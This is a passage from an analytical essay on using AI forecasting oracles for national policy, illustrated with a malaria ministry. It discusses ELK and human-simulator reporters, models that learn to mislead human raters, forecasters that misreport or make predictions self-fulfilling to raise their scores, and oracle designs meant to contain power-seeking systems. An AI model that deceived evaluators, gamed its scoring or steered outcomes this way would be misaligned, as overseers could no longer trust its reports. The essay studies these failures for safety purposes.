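`direct translator: answer = what the system's own model implies`

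`human simulator: answer = what a person would conclude from the sensors`

These give different answers only when people would be wrong, and people can't label those cases correctly because they don't know they are wrong.

Suppose a malaria plan moves all testing to clinics near main roads. Recorded cases fall to zero, but people in remote villages are still being infected. The earlier plan to close rural clinics exploited a score based on recorded cases, and the ministry could fix that by changing the score. Here the ministry asks the right question, whether anyone will be infected in year ten. A human simulator answers no, because an experienced official would conclude that from the records, even though the system's own model may include the infections.

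ARC's contest announcement offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new training methods and listed features that could make the problem especially hard. The system's concepts may be so unlike ours that translating them takes far more computation than imitating a person, so training that favours quick answers would favour the human simulator. Once the tampering has happened, there may be no further test that reveals it. The steps leading to it may also look nothing like those leading to tampering that people can detect, so training on detectable cases might not help. ARC could describe a case that defeated every method it had thought of, but said such cases may or may not come up in practice.

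ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds. A diamond is safe in one, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera, so both look identical on screen. A human simulator, which reports what a person watching the screen would believe, has to give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

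Friedl and colleagues prove two mathematical results about systems that learn from feedback on their answers. The first is that if evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, any system capable enough to get the best possible feedback in all conditions will report what the evaluators believe. If officials always credited spraying for falls in malaria that were due to drought, the system would learn to credit spraying too.

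Friedl and colleagues' other result applies even if the evaluators make no mistakes in training. If the evaluators would be wrong in some situation outside training, and the training method doesn't prefer one equally capable system to another, training may still produce a simulator of the evaluators. The researchers add that their results also cover systems without goals, such as the Scientist AI.

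This result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that systems will be dishonest. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the network, which ARC suspected a solution would need. The proofs assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which isn't true in ARC's hardest cases.

Bengio offers a partial answer in a talk on the Scientist AI, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). The system would sort statements into true, false and unknown, after training on statements its developers had marked as facts. Bengio argues that, with enough data and computing power, people could trust its confident answers, though it might leave out some of what it has learned. Since the future is uncertain, the ministry would ask about probabilities, e.g. whether the chance of success lies between 70% and 75%,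 which has a definite answer. If the system can't confirm that the risk of harm is low enough, people should not carry out the plan.

That would be a great help to a cautious ministry, though it would probably get "unknown" most often for the unfamiliar plans it most needs advice about. It is also unclear how well the argument holds, given Friedl and colleagues' second result, which assumes correct training labels. A system might learn to report what people would consider certain. Bengio also couldn't completely rule out that a statement's meaning inside the system might drift from its ordinary meaning.

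Better graphics do not solve the problem. Developers judge tables, maps and simulated villages by whether they look right to people, and a human simulator can produce displays that do. If the predictor builds a village from what cameras would record, visitors will see the empty clinic and no sick villagers. Walking around the village, as ank proposes, might even make them more confident.

### How cheaply can people check?

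The danger is much smaller when people can check an answer without relying on the system that gave it. Questions differ enormously in this respect:

| Question | How people can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this proof valid? | A computer checks every step | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
| Does this protein bind to its target? | A laboratory makes it and tests it | Whether it would be a safe and useful drug |
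| Do new nets reduce malaria in one district? | Staff run a trial for a few seasons | Whether they would work elsewhere, and for how long |
| Which research project is more promising? | Experts compare the proposals | Whether the experts are right |
| Is a gene drive a good idea? | The country releases it and waits | How to undo it if the answer is no |

People don't need to trust whoever wrote a proof, because a proof checker such as Lean applies the same fixed rules to a student's proof and to one from a system that everybody suspects. People do have to read the statement being proved, much as the ministry has to read the test that the system made from its question.

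Proteins, Yudkowsky's example, are a little harder to judge, but laboratories can now partly test them as a matter of routine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design new proteins. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their targets, after specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and screened the candidates. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a rate of 19%.

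A designer that fails nine times in ten is still useful when failures matter little. If each design has an independent 10.9% chance of working, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of at least one success. The ministry can't try 20 national campaigns. It also matters that the test is physical, because a computer score is itself a prediction. On a benchmark scored by computer, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but 凤凰网 notes that these results still await laboratory confirmation.

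Research proposals are harder still to judge, because experts often disagree about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals that a language model had written. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% when only confident preferences were counted. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

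The final test consists of 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five. People agreed with its labels an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model in the August 2026 study, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. The 77% overstates how often people agree in general, because the test leaves out most of the cases they disagree on. It also measures only agreement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model had used very little text to think, so both might do better with more effort.

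AI reviewers may also be too generous. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 real machine-learning proposals, using labels derived from reviewers' comments, and found a persistent bias towards optimism. A ministry that asks another AI to screen its eight plans should allow for this bias, especially since the search has already favoured plans whose flaws are hard to see.

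The ministry can make a long plan easier to check by asking for early predictions, such as the number of cases in ten pilot districts after a year, and can stop the plan if those predictions fail. Successful predictions are weaker evidence, because the drug resistance in the 60 bad futures might not appear until year six. With the gene drive, even a failed early prediction could come too late for the ministry to stop it.

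### Experiments with human judges

Researchers have tried to help people judge work they couldn't judge well alone. The UK's AI Security Institute describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding AI systems for intended behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. Ordinary training on human ratings can make judging harder.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Subjects had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer to a question about a long text, or to a programming problem, was correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that subjects approved rose by 24 percentage points for the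 text questions and 18 for the programming problems.

Those models were far weaker than today's, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest, but the ministry example can still illustrate the effect. If the ministry's reviewers caught 36% of harmful plans instead of 60%, the chance of picking a harmful plan would rise from 2.1% to 3.3% under the earlier veto formula.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters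 more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports a similar result with human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after hearing two opposing experts, compared with 74% after hearing a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

These results are encouraging, but the debaters could quote from the story and the judges could verify the quotations. Debaters forecasting year eight of a malaria campaign would have no record of that year to quote. Debate should work best on the parts of a forecast that depend on present evidence, such as whether the case counts miss a border region. It would do little about an error that both debaters had picked up from the same predictor. The discussions in TASTE have a similar limit, since discussion can make experts agree more without making them more accurate.

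### Outcomes that change what people value

People also can't learn from better checking how much an outcome is worth to them. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) sets aside errors and bias in AI systems and asks how much these systems could help with easy, hard and transformative choices.

In an easy choice, people can in principle rank the options by expected value, and AI makes this faster and more accurate. In a hard choice, the options are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Villiger's example is whether to become a physician or a philosopher. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice, but someone torn between them would probably still be torn despite the higher salary. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Villiger argues that people can resolve such a choice by committing to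 one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it. A conversation with an AI may help them find that reason, but they have to adopt it themselves.

A ranking score can't represent this. Any two scores are either equal or one is higher, so every hard choice looks easy. The nationwide package scored 55 and seasonal treatment with screened houses scored 52. If the first would save more lives and the second would leave families with better homes, the plans might be on a par, and the three-point gap would hide that. Data on past choices won't reveal such cases either, because someone who has committed to an option picks it as consistently as someone who always preferred it. Villiger suggests that developers program systems to flag likely cases, such as those where the values at stake differ in kind and neither clearly outweighs the other.

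Transformative choices are harder to judge. They lead to an experience unlike any the person has had, and that experience may change what the person values. The standard example is becoming a parent. An AI could collect reports from thousands of parents and pick out those most like the user, but its prediction would still describe how similar people value parenthood, because the user has no comparable experience. Even a perfect prediction would not settle how much weight the user ought to give to present values and how much to the new ones.

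Suppose one malaria plan would move remote villages into towns. The simulation shows that 30% of the residents want this now, and that 90% will be glad of it in year ten because they will have come to value town life. If the ranking gives future opinion a weight w, between 0 and 1, the plan's approval in per cent is

`30 × (1 − w) + 90 × w = 30 + 60w`

It reaches a majority only if w is above a third. The predictor can supply the 30 and the 90, but people have to choose w, and a display that shows only the total would hide that choice.

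Villiger's argument is about individuals and doesn't apply neatly to governments. Many countries have already ended malaria, so the ministry can ask people who lived through the change. Residents can also vote on what the country will do, though a vote doesn't settle whose values should count. The problem would be more serious for a question without precedent, such as whether to let everyone live for 500 years. People already make transformative choices without an oracle, and Villiger concludes only that AI doesn't make them easier to settle rationally.

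### The people in the simulation

A detailed forecast might also do harm before anyone looks at it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom raised the possibility in *Thinking inside the box* that detailed simulations of people have moral status. If a simulated villager can suffer, a forecast in which he catches malaria harms him even if the ministry doesn't pick that plan.

Simulating a million plans for a country of 20 million people, with 1,000 futures for each plan, would involve 2 × 10^16 simulated people, more than 100,000 times as many as have ever lived. Most of the simulated people would live under plans the system then rejected, including the terrible ones.

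Ordinary malaria forecasts don't need anything so detailed. Epidemiologists often use equations for how many people are susceptible, infected or immune, and the numbers in them presumably don't feel anything. More detail becomes useful when a plan depends on what people will decide, such as whether villagers will accept yearly injections or how a particular president will react to stray mosquitoes. A very capable predictor might form a detailed model of that president without being asked to. Lifelike displays also require more detail, since a village that people can walk around in needs inhabitants who respond to visitors.

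Nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need before it mattered morally, so developers can't set a limit with much confidence. They could reduce the risk by using the coarsest model adequate for the question and running detailed simulations only for the eight plans on the list. With 1,000 futures per plan, they would still simulate 160 billion people, somewhat more than the number of humans ever born.

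## Can the system gain by misreporting, or by making its forecasts come true?

An oracle could have accurate forecasts for all eight malaria plans and still display false ones if its training rewarded false ones more. Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the estimate behind an answer. They can only wait for the outcome and reward accuracy. Rewarding accuracy also rewards honesty in a weather forecast, but it may not in a list of plans, because the list affects which plan people try and how well it goes.

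### Paying for honest probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a way of paying a forecaster under which the honest probability earns the most on average, provided the forecast doesn't affect the event. A common one pays 1 minus the squared error. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it rains and 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, the average score is

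`1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²`

The forecaster can change only the last term, which is zero when p equals q, so the honest report gets the highest expected score. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the rule gave a score of p when it rained and 1 − p when it didn't, a forecaster who believed in a 70% chance of rain would maximize their expected score by reporting 100%.

The middle term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. An honest forecaster earns 1 on average for a certain event but 0.75 for a coin toss. This difference is harmless when the forecast is about rain, since no forecaster can make the weather more predictable.

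### Calling the best plan hopeless

Suppose a ministry has two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.8 and plan B with probability 0.1. The ministry carries out whichever has the higher forecast and scores the oracle on that plan alone, because it never learns how the other would have gone.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Plan carried out | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 10% (honest) | A | 0.84 |
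| 0% (false) | 10% (honest) | B | 0.91 |

The false forecast for A doesn't hurt the oracle's record, because nobody tries A. The ministry ends up with a plan that will probably fail, and the oracle's record looks excellent because its forecast for that plan was accurate.

The same rule would distort the ministry's list of eight plans. An honest forecast of 12% for the present programme scores 0.89 on average, the highest of the eight. An honest forecast of 74% for the nationwide package scores 0.81. An oracle that maximised this score would do best if the ministry kept the present programme, and it could bring that about by describing the other seven plans as nearly hopeless.

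Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule gives a single forecaster the right incentives if the decision maker always takes the plan that looks best (explained in Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*). A symmetric rule scores all outcomes the same way, so it doesn't require anyone to specify which ones are good. Othman and Sandholm's example uses a logarithmic score and two plans with 50% and 25% chances of success. The forecaster gets a higher expected score by reporting 20% for the first plan, so that the decision maker adopts the second, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

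Consulting several forecasters in turn gives them a different reason to misreport. Markets for forecasts often pay each participant for improving on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is really 70% and that B's is correct. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the market's forecast for B needed no correction. If the expert instead lowers B's figure to below 70%, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's figure.

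### Choosing at random

The system again does best by reporting honestly if every plan has some chance of being tried. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students who know which question it will be neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by picking the question at random and giving more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked.

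The weight is 1 divided by the probability of picking that plan. Say the ministry takes the top plan 99% of the time and the other plan 1% of the time. It divides the score by 0.99 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second, so the oracle's average total is

`0.99 × (score for top plan / 0.99) + 0.01 × (score for other plan / 0.01)`

which is just the two scores added together. Changing the order of the plans no longer changes the total. Honest forecasts for A and B earn 0.84 + 0.91 = 1.75, while calling A hopeless earns 0.20 + 0.91 = 1.11. Chen and colleagues prove that a market for such forecasts can strictly reward honesty about every plan only if every plan has a chance.

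The ministry must be willing to act on the random draw, though. One time in 100, that means spending ten years on a plan it expects to fail. If one of the plans would kill a million people, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking it means 1,000 deaths on average. Few governments would go through with that draw, and an oracle that could predict their refusal would have no reason to forecast the plan honestly.

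A rarer draw also requires larger payments. At one chance in a million, the ministry must multiply the score by a million when the draw happens, and Chen and colleagues show that its maximum payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. For an AI system, the payment is a training signal rather than money, so developers could make it large. But Hudson points out that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data, and national malaria campaigns produce about one result per decade.

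### Giving the adviser a stake

The ministry could avoid random choices by asking only for a recommendation and paying according to how well the recommended plan turns out. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) identifies the payments that make an adviser recommend the best plan and report honestly how good it is. Apart from edge cases, they all amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project.

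Suppose one share pays 1 if the recommended plan succeeds, and the adviser can buy any fraction of it at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The adviser keeps buying until the price reaches the plan's chance of success. If plan A has an 80% chance, the adviser buys 0.8 of the share for 0.32 and expects 0.64 back, a profit of 0.32. If plan B has a 10% chance, the expected profit is only 0.005. The adviser therefore recommends A, and people can infer its 80% chance from the size of the purchase.

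The ministry can't rely on anything else the system tells it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scoring rule of this kind can also strictly reward honesty about other details, such as the chance of drug resistance, without weakening the incentive to recommend the best plan. Scoring those details would favour plans whose details are easy to predict. If the best plan has four equally likely outcomes and a bad plan has one certain outcome, their version of the squared-error score gives an average of 0.25 for the best plan and 1 for the bad one. This method therefore can't guarantee a list of options with an honest, full forecast for each plan.

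The method also gives the system a stake in the result, which designers of oracles usually want to avoid. For example, an adviser holding shares that pay out if no cases are recorded profits if the ministry closes the clinics that record them. Hudson adds that people must specify what they value, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes their values or their ability to report honestly.

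A forecaster might have its own stake in the decision from the start. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a 2011 paper by Boutilier, models such an expert. In Chen and colleagues' description of the remedy, the decision maker compensates the expert for any loss the decision causes. That works for a consultant who owns shares in a net factory, but with an AI system whose goals nobody intended, the ministry wouldn't know what to compensate.

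### Two forecasters who compete

Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters about every plan and pay each one the difference between its own accuracy and the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters,

`score of first = accuracy of first − accuracy of second`

The two forecasters' scores always add up to zero. If both are honest, each scores zero, whichever plan the ministry adopts. Moving the ministry to a more predictable plan makes both forecasters more accurate but doesn't change the difference in their accuracy.

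The ministry also needs a suitable way to combine the forecasts. In Hudson's main theorem, it accepts the most favourable forecast for each plan and adopts the plan that then looks best. Suppose the first forecaster calls plan A hopeless and the second gives the honest 80%. The ministry still adopts A, and the first forecaster loses by 0.20 − 0.84 = −0.64. If both call A hopeless, the ministry adopts B and both earn zero, but either could have earned 0.64 by telling the truth. A forecaster who exaggerates B's chances to 90% to get it adopted also loses by 0.64 to a rival who gives it 10%.

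Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the ministry adopts the best plan and both forecasts for that plan are honest. Averaging the two forecasts also works under a common assumption about the decision maker's preferences. With three or more forecasters, averaging needs further conditions, because one forecaster may not be able to outweigh the rest. Hudson also shows that any symmetric rule with these incentives must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

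The forecasts for rejected plans are less reliable, since no score depends on them. A large enough lie about one of these plans could let the rival gain by getting it adopted, but smaller errors might remain. If the ministry wants accurate forecasts for the other plans too, it can choose at random among the plans it would be willing to carry out. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires giving a catastrophic plan a chance of being chosen.

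The theory assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one of them is wrong, the other can gain by misreporting. Suppose the first forecaster knows that A has an 80% chance and B a 10% chance, while the second sincerely reports 75% for A and 78% for B. If the first is honest, the ministry adopts A, and the first wins by only 0.05² = 0.0025. If the first lowers its figure for A to 75%, the highest forecast is the second's mistaken 78% for B. The ministry then adopts B, and the first forecaster, which correctly gave B 10%, wins by 0.68², or about 0.46.

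Hudson is less worried about forecasters having different information when both are part of the same model, and tested this in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the choice of action. Ordinary models became very accurate about whichever action the simulated decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions fell after an early rise, and the decisions stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions and the quality of decisions kept improving, even when random changes to the network made the two forecasts differ. In a second experiment, zero-sum training removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training in a setting where forecasts had no influence.

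The ministry can narrow a million plans to one in about 20 steps by asking which half of the candidates contains the best plan, then repeating the question on that half. Hudson also describes a shortcut that needs only one final comparison. But each plan has to specify everything the forecast might influence. Hudson's example is a professor who asks about restaurants without specifying what to order. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the food could lead them to order a cheaper meal. Similarly, "seasonal drug treatment" doesn't specify how hard the district staff will work, and a pessimistic forecast may discourage them.

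### Forecasts that change the outcome

Economists and philosophers worried about performative predictions, which change what they forecast, long before anyone built an AI system. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a simple example with 26 fictional companies, whose investors and customers react to a published profit forecast:

`actual profit = 0.7 × profit without a forecast + 0.6 × forecast`

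Suppose a company would earn 6 if no forecast were published, but publishing one changes its profit to 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. If the oracle forecasts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so a forecast that was right before publication is wrong afterwards. Forecasting 7.8 raises the profit to 8.88, and forecasting 8.88 raises it to about 9.53. Repeated corrections bring the forecast closer to 10.5, the only one that stays correct after publication, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

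This happens outside simulations too. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and chip companies then used his forecast as a shared timetable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Moore as saying that the forecast became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", and argues that such forecasts can be useful for coordination. A malaria forecast that persuades donors, drug makers and district officials to prepare for the same plan could also be useful for this.

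Forecasts can come true in this way even if the system has no skill. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system supposedly predicted their choice. The researchers had secretly fixed the predictions in advance. When the system always predicted two boxes, people adapted and its accuracy rose, although it had learned nothing. When it always predicted one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. A ministry that judged an oracle by its record could mistake people's adaptation to its forecasts for skill, and trust it more as a result.

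A system that maximises a proper score can score higher by using this influence. Suppose publicity affects a malaria plan so that its chance of success is 36% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. Publishing 60% makes the chance 60%, and the forecast scores an average of 0.760 under the squared-error rule. Publishing 80% raises the chance to only 68%, so the forecast is inaccurate, but it scores 0.768 because the outcome has become easier to predict. For a less promising plan, whose chance is 24% plus 0.4 times the forecast, the accurate forecast is 40%. The highest-scoring forecast is 20%, and publishing it cuts the plan's chance from 40% to 32%.

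*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that reports chosen to maximise the score are generally inaccurate when the forecast can influence the outcome. If there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-confirming one, but the paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. The ministry could therefore use such a rule for "success or failure", but not for a forecast that distinguishes full success, a few remaining cases and a return of the disease.

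Another option is to audit the forecaster and penalise it for manipulation. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes scoring rules that combine payment with audits and, in a simple model, remove the incentive to manipulate. The auditor must be able to recognise a manipulative forecast, which is harder if the forecaster knows far more.

### When several forecasts would come true

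Some questions have more than one self-confirming answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the answer is 10%, funding and effort dwindle, and 10% is correct. If it is 90%, everyone works harder, and 90% is correct. An answer of 80% would also confirm itself, but it is unstable because a slightly different figure would set off a drift towards 10% or 90%.

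All three answers are accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle should give. The squared-error score gives 0.91 to both 10% and 90%, so it doesn't favor either of them. A system with even a slight preference between success and failure could choose the answer that serves that preference without making an inaccurate forecast. A system with no preference must still give an answer, and that answer will largely determine what happens to the company.

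Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule. Under certain conditions, one end of the range is the outcome if the oracle gives no answer, and the other is the self-confirming answer that people would reach by starting from that outcome and repeatedly correcting the forecast. For the company above, the range would be a profit of 6 to 10.5. If the start-up had a 40% chance without any forecast, corrections from 40% would lead down to 10%, so its range would be 10% to 40% and would leave out the optimistic answers. A second version of the rule includes every self-confirming answer, and in Heitzig's worked example it gives 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help the founder much.

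One of the conditions is that people react to a range as they would to some figure inside it, but real investors may dislike uncertainty itself. Ranges are also awkward to rank. If one plan has a range of 30% to 80% and another 50% to 60%, somebody has to decide whether to sort by the bottom, middle or top.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs that are meant to be safe even if the oracle is extremely intelligent and would use its answers to gain power if that raised its reward. The first is the counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer. One round goes like this:

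1. People ask about something that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle writes its answer, which nobody has seen yet.
3. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. The chance of this is small.
4. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. The automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and pays the oracle.
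5. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because its reward is always zero in rounds where someone reads the answer. Its best strategy is to forecast correctly what would happen if nobody read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on their 26 companies. Its error in the hidden rounds fell to zero. An error remained in the other rounds because the network kept forecasting 6 for a company that earned 7.8 once people had read the forecast. Heitzig objects to the approach because anyone reading the answer already knows that the assumption behind it is false.

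The oracle can give long answers and handle several questions in one round, as long as the automatic system can score them all. When an answer is hidden, people must not respond by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then include the effects of the second oracle's answer, which people might read.

The main difficulty with plans is that somebody has to carry them out even in the rounds where the oracle's answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden. In the hidden rounds the ministry has no option list, so it would presumably keep its present programme. The oracle would then earn a reward for forecasting that programme and nothing for its forecasts of the other seven plans. To get honest forecasts for those,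 the ministry would have to pick plans without advice and carry them out nationwide, which has the same drawback as choosing at random.

Training the oracle this way would also take far too long. If the draw hides one answer in 20, only one question in 20 produces a reward, and the reward for a ten-year plan arrives ten years later. Developers could instead train the oracle on short-term questions, but then they could only hope that it would answer long-term ones as honestly, because the reward would not have trained it on those.

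### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle's possible answers. People write a list of answers they consider safe, perhaps just "yes" and "no", and the oracle picks one. They read it, act on it, observe what happens and then reward the oracle. The list can also be all messages below a certain length, if people can estimate how long a message must be to do harm.

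The reward must cover only the current question. Otherwise the oracle could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Using several oracles at once carries the same risk. If five bits is the longest message that people trust, one oracle can choose among 32 answers. Two oracles that each supply half of a longer answer can together choose among 1,024, and nobody has checked all the combinations. Using two oracles is safe only if people can score and shut down the first before they start the second.

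An oracle's answer can influence the outcome because people read it beforehand. An oracle asked to name next week's best-performing stock could pick one that will rise because it was named. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely result makes it likely.

The design can handle some questions that an automatic system couldn't score. To find out which research project is most promising, people could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice to have done. That judgment can be entirely subjective. The ministry could test bed nets in a similar way, using the recommended type in some districts and a random type in others.

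| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How much rain will fall in the north next month? | Works well, since rain gauges settle it | Works well with a short list of ranges |
| Which of five nets kills most mosquitoes in a laboratory? | Works if the laboratory tests them without seeing the answer | Works well |
| How much will donors pledge next year? | Leaves out the effect of the forecast on donors | Can name a figure that donors then treat as a target |
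| Which national plan should the ministry adopt? | Earns nothing for forecasts of plans that nobody would try without advice | Needs another plan for comparison, and the recommendation may help its own choice succeed |

National plans fit the second design badly too. A country can't run two ten-year campaigns on the same population or confine a gene drive to half its districts. Publishing the recommendation may also attract the money and staff that make the plan succeed. Since people write the list, the oracle can't suggest a plan they haven't thought of.

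### Forecasts without a score to maximise

Calling plan A hopeless, or publishing 80% to push the true chance up to 68%, makes sense only for a system that selects its reports for the score they will earn. Ordinary training on past events doesn't directly reward either, because no forecast can change the past. But Hudson lists several ways a model could start to steer outcomes. It might search possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score, whether its developers built in that search or it emerged in training. Developers or customers might keep the models whose forecasts came true most often. A model trained only on history might also behave differently once it can influence events.

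Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor whose training never rewards an answer for its effects. That training would give it no incentive to call A hopeless. Its forecasts could still be wrong for plans that nobody tries, since no outcome ever corrects them. This is an ordinary lack of evidence, which the ministry can reduce with trials.

Honesty also doesn't determine which forecast the system should publish when several would each come true if published. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold picks one by written rules that people can audit. One such rule is to pick the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Readable code then makes the choice instead of the network, but that choice still steers the outcome, in a direction set by whoever wrote the rule.

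Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once people respond to it. Suppose officials run an emergency spraying campaign whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%, and the campaign cuts the chance from 90% to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because officials don't spray and the chance stays at 90%. Any higher forecast is too high, because they spray and the chance falls to 10%. The scaffold can pick the figure with the smallest error, but here that error is about 40 percentage points. Publishing both conditional forecasts, 90% without spraying and 10% with it, would be more useful, because neither depends on what officials decide after reading them.

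An option list provides conditional forecasts, but the order of the list can also affect the outcomes. Suppose two plans would have a 62% and a 60% chance of success if nobody published a ranking, and donors give the top-ranked plan enough extra money to raise its chance by 8 points. If the first plan is on top, the correct forecasts are 70% for the first and 60% for the second. If the second is on top, they are 68% for the second and 62% for the first. Both lists are accurate, and both put the plan with the higher chance first. An honest predictor can work out both, but the ministry will see only one unless somebody designs the display to show that the other exists.

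## What happens when people choose from a machine's ranking today?

The order of a list can influence the minister who reads it as well as donors. Researchers have measured how voters, doctors and other people respond to rankings and advice from machines, and the 2026 war on Iran is a case where lives were at stake. All these systems were far less capable than the ministry's oracle, so some of the results apply to it better than others.

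### How far the order moves people

The best-known experiments on the order of results used a mock search engine. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The volunteers said which candidate they preferred, researched the candidates on the search engine, and then stated their preference again. Everyone in an experiment could open the same web pages, but some people saw the pages favouring one candidate first, others saw those favouring the opponent first, and a control group saw a mixture.

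Epstein and Robertson found that biased search rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and they could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it. If 50 people in 100 supported the candidate favoured by the rankings before the search, a 20% shift means that 60 did afterwards.

The same researchers found the effect again in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), which reports three more experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. In the replication, preferences shifted by 39.0%, which would take the candidate from 50 supporters to about 70.

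Draws and colleagues (2021) got a different result in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a balanced set of search results and changed only the order. Opinions moved by about the same amount whatever the order was. Their exploratory analysis suggested that people adopt whichever view is most common among the pages they read. If so, a biased ranking influences opinions mainly by determining which pages people open.

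That would reassure a minister with eight plans, since she can read them all. It is less reassuring about step 5 of the cycle, where the system drops nearly a million plans she never sees. The orderings in the experiments also contained no useful information about the candidates, whereas the oracle's ranking is supposed to reflect quality. The better the oracle's record, the more reason the minister has to follow it, so its ranking will probably influence her more than Kadoodle's influenced voters, even if nobody has biased it.

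### Do people improve on the machine?

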